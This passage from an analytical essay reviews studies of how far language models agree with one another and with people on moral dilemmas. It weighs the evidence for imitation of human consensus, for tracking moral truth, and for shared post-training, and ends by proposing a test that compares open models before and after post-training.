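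The increase may also have nothing to do with better judgment. Suppose extended reasoning changed some verdicts without tending to bring the models together. Madur picked the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without extended reasoning, so we would still expect more agreement on those scenarios with it, just as the pupils who did worst on one test tend to do better on the next. We would also expect less agreement on the other 79, and the models were no longer unanimous on four of those. We calculate that the models gained about 27 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios and lost 16 on the rest, out of a total of roughly 1,000. Alpha for the whole set hardly changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.79.

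Some of the models also reasoned very little. Claude averaged 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how careful reflection would affect the models' disagreements.

### How closely the models match people

Machidon and colleagues compared models with people on 500 short items, 100 from each of the five parts of the public benchmark ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91% of the labels on average, and the human annotators agreed with one another on 88%. Each model matched the annotators' majority on 88% or 89% of items.

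The models appear to imitate human consensus, but their departures from it are not independent. Each model departs from the annotators' majority on about 11% of items. If these departures were independent, two models would both depart on about 1.3% of items and agree with each other on about 80%. They actually agree on 91%, which requires both to depart on about 7%. So when one model departs from the human majority, a second model does too about 60% of the time.

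It is less clear why the models depart from the majority label together. Three people from a pool of five, with a broadly Central European background, labelled each item. Their rate of agreement implies that they split 2–1 on about 18% of the items, where the majority depends on one person's opinion. A model that accurately predicted what most people think might depart from such a majority, and other models that did so would depart from it too.

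But the models also agreed with each other against unanimous annotators. In one item, someone who has sold a customer a nice truck expects the customer to recommend the business. All the annotators thought this expectation was reasonable, but none of the three frontier models did. Perhaps the models are right that the customer owes the seller nothing more, or perhaps they share too strict an idea of what people deserve. The labels would be the same either way, so, as with care homes, we cannot tell whether the models have better judgment or a shared bias.

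Memorization is another possible cause. The ETHICS items and their original labels have been public since at least 2021, so all three models may have trained on them. Machidon and colleagues collected new labels from people, but the old ones may still be in the models' training data. Wherever an old label differs from the new majority, models that memorized the old one would all disagree with the new annotators.

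Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took more care to avoid testing models on posts they had memorized. They took posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each post and kept only the rewrites that it no longer recognized as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgments each. They put each dilemma to each of ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the models and the people judged the behaviour acceptable.

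The gap between the models' share and the people's share averaged 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models, which did best individually. Combining all the models' answers reduced the gap to 22 points. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but for OpenAI's models it reached about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

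The measure makes something like this inevitable. A judge who has a firm view of every dilemma and always sides with the majority would have a gap of 5 points where 95% of people find the behaviour acceptable, and 45 points where 55% do. She would look worse on the divided cases despite siding with the majority on those too. A judge who always knew the right answer would also have large gaps wherever people were divided. The finding therefore fits all three explanations.

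Results in the preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) suggest that firmness accounts for part of the gap. The preprint also reports results with the models' sampling set to favour the most probable answer almost every time. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 34 points at this setting, where its answers varied less, compared with 25 points when less probable answers could appear more often.

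### The models of a few years ago

Earlier models agreed with one another much less. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, January 2025) reports the verdicts of seven models on 10,826 posts from the same forum. GPT-3.5 had an alpha of 0.31 with GPT-4 and only 0.13 with Claude Haiku. Llama 2 and Mistral had negative alphas with all the other models, meaning they disagreed more than chance would predict. The models were mostly more consistent with themselves than with one another. When asked again, GPT-4 scored 0.85 and Claude Haiku 0.89, though Llama 2 scored only 0.37.

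In one post, a woman with social anxiety asks her sibling to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive, and the sibling refuses. The models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The seven models gave four different verdicts, and no more than two agreed on any one. If there is one right answer, at least five of the seven were wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because it drew so many different verdicts. On most posts three to five of the models agreed, which on the same assumption means at least two to four were wrong.

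The difference between these alphas and Madur's 0.78 does not measure convergence, because the posts were long and had five possible verdicts, while Madur's scenarios were short and had two. Some of the models were also small and seem to have misunderstood the task. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, compared with 17% for Reddit's users. Mistral apparently took the forum's vulgar label literally and often hesitated to apply it to just one of the parties.

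Still, learning from large amounts of web text was not enough to make the seven models' verdicts agree. Greater ability and later training have probably both contributed to the agreement among newer models. The more of the seven models blamed or excused a writer, the more Reddit users had done the same, so the models did follow human consensus as a group, as all three explanations predict.

### The same verdict for different reasons

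When the annotators and models in Machidon and colleagues' study judged an everyday act to be wrong, they also chose one or more reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of reasons by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, if one set contains only avoiding harm and the other contains avoiding harm and telling the truth, the overlap is 0.5.

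| Who was compared | Overlap in reasons for everyday cases |
|---|---|
| Frontier models with one another | 0.69 |
| Human annotators with one another | 0.42 |
| Human annotators with models | 0.35 |

The last figure includes four smaller open models as well as the frontier ones. People's reasons overlap with one another's at only 0.42, so a model's reasons differ from a person's only a little more than another person's do. The models' overlap with one another is more surprising. They cannot have memorized these reasons from ETHICS, because Machidon and colleagues added the list of principles themselves.

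Other items make it doubtful that the models have converged on the correct reasons. In one, a driver says she need not pay cash at a toll booth because she has stolen the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong.

The annotators' answer seems better justified. Stealing a car is wrong, but it has nothing to do with whether one should pay a toll. Across all the items about excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common choice, at 38%, while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models, unlike the annotators, may have taken the label to describe the whole situation. Even if so, they all read it in much the same way, which is more likely due to similar training than to insight.

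The comments on Reddit show a similar difference in variety. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 82% of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a model repeats itself much as one person would if she answered the same dilemma 32 times, and answers from 32 different people would vary more. But the figures cover models from several companies, and we would expect more variety if the models had simply picked up the range of opinion in their corpora.

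*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found another kind of uniformity, in the style of models' moral reasoning. The study classified answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through obeying society's rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. Most adults reason at about stage 4, and only about 20% of adults' answers are at stage 5 or 6. Of more than 600 answers from 13 models, 86% were at those two stages. The models used the same elevated style whether the dilemma concerned a lifeboat, a broken promise or stolen food, and even the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, averaged above stage 5.

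Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, and suspect that preference training taught the models to talk about rights and dignity without understanding them. Their own results only partly support this. A version of Qwen tuned for coding, which they say had much less training of this kind, used a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the averages of six of the other 12 models. They also admit that the argument may be circular, since the highest stages describe the kind of answer that graders reward, and other AI models did the scoring. And a principled person might well appeal to principles in every dilemma. We would expect similar post-training to produce a uniform style, but that style is very little evidence about whether the verdicts are true.

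### Stated reasons and real ones

All these findings concern the reasons that models state. Machidon and colleagues say that such reasons are not evidence of what produced the verdict, and some of Madur's results suggest that the two can differ. Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory it was applying. Turning on extended reasoning changed the theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1% to 9%. Claude changed its theory in nine scenarios and its verdict in one. If a model can change its theory and nearly always keep its verdict, the theory probably did little to determine the verdict, though this isn't proof, because different theories often recommend the same act.

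The principle a model states in one scenario can also conflict with its verdict in another. In the original trolley problem, GPT-5.5 permitted pulling the lever and stated that when every option involves harm, one should choose the option that costs the fewest lives. That principle would require pushing the stranger in the footbridge case, but GPT-5.5 answered "not permissible" and stated that it is wrong to kill an innocent person as a means to a good outcome. The first principle leaves out whatever led the model to treat the two cases differently. Many people give the same pair of answers and have just as much trouble explaining them.

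Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar argue that tests of a model's moral competence should assess its reasoning as well as its verdicts. A model can give the right verdict because it memorized it from a textbook, because its graders liked that answer, or by luck. Competence also requires noticing which details matter, judging how much they matter, and recognizing when important information is missing.

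The three and two colleagues tested these skills in six models in a 2025 study, *Discerning What Matters*. On short cases of the usual kind, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the important details were mixed in with irrelevant ones, several did significantly worse than those people. Comparing verdicts on tidy scenarios, such as Madur's or those in ETHICS, would miss this weakness, and five models that all had it could still agree.

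Their proposal has a difficulty. If we grade a model's reasons as we would grade an essay, a model that has learned to produce impressive reasons will do well. One way to address this is to change the facts that the model cites. If it excuses a theft because the thief's children are hungry, we can ask about the same theft with children who are well fed. If the verdict stays the same, hunger was probably not the reason.

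Passing this test would show that a reason affects the verdict, but we would still have to decide whether it was a good reason.

### The same dilemma in six languages

Translating a moral dilemma also changes something that should not affect the verdict, while keeping the act the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their verdicts varied considerably with the language. If the translation is accurate and a model condemns an act in Spanish but permits it in Hindi, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

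The models were not adopting the moral views of each language's speakers either. One set of dilemmas came with judgments from native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 means the models' verdicts matched those judgments perfectly, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Their explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations of the model that scored best overall, a version of Qwen, and found that it appealed mainly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty came first.

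Poor comprehension could explain much of this apparent evidence against truth-tracking. The models had between 2 and 70 billion weights, and models of that size often handle Hindi less well than English. A model that misreads a story may give the wrong verdict even if its moral judgment is sound. The experiment would be more informative with frontier models, which read all six languages well.

Farid and colleagues also compared more than 26,000 answers with training text and found that only about 3% of the wording matched exactly. This shows that the models were not reciting their training data, but not that they reached their opinions independently, since a student can put a teacher's view in her own words.

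### Choosing between the explanations

Simple imitation of human consensus does not easily explain why the models jointly depart from the judgments of Machidon and colleagues' annotators, or why the models' reasons draw on a narrow range of values. If Madur's list is right, imitation does not easily explain the nine policy dilemmas either. Truth-tracking does not easily explain the models' shared answer about the stolen car. It also does not easily explain the 27 errors, unless its supporters limit their claim to easier questions.

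The hypothesis that models agree because of similar post-training fits nearly all the evidence, partly because it predicts so little. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which answers the graders preferred, so we can explain almost any agreement by supposing that they preferred the answer the models gave. The hypothesis would be more convincing if someone showed that the agreement appears during post-training.

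Researchers could test this with open models, whose developers often publish the versions from before and after post-training. They would put Madur's policy dilemmas to both versions of several models, with a few solved examples in the prompt to get the earlier versions to answer. If the earlier versions disagreed about predictive policing and the finished ones didn't, post-training would be the likely cause of the agreement. If the earlier versions already agreed, researchers would have to look for the cause in the pretraining data.
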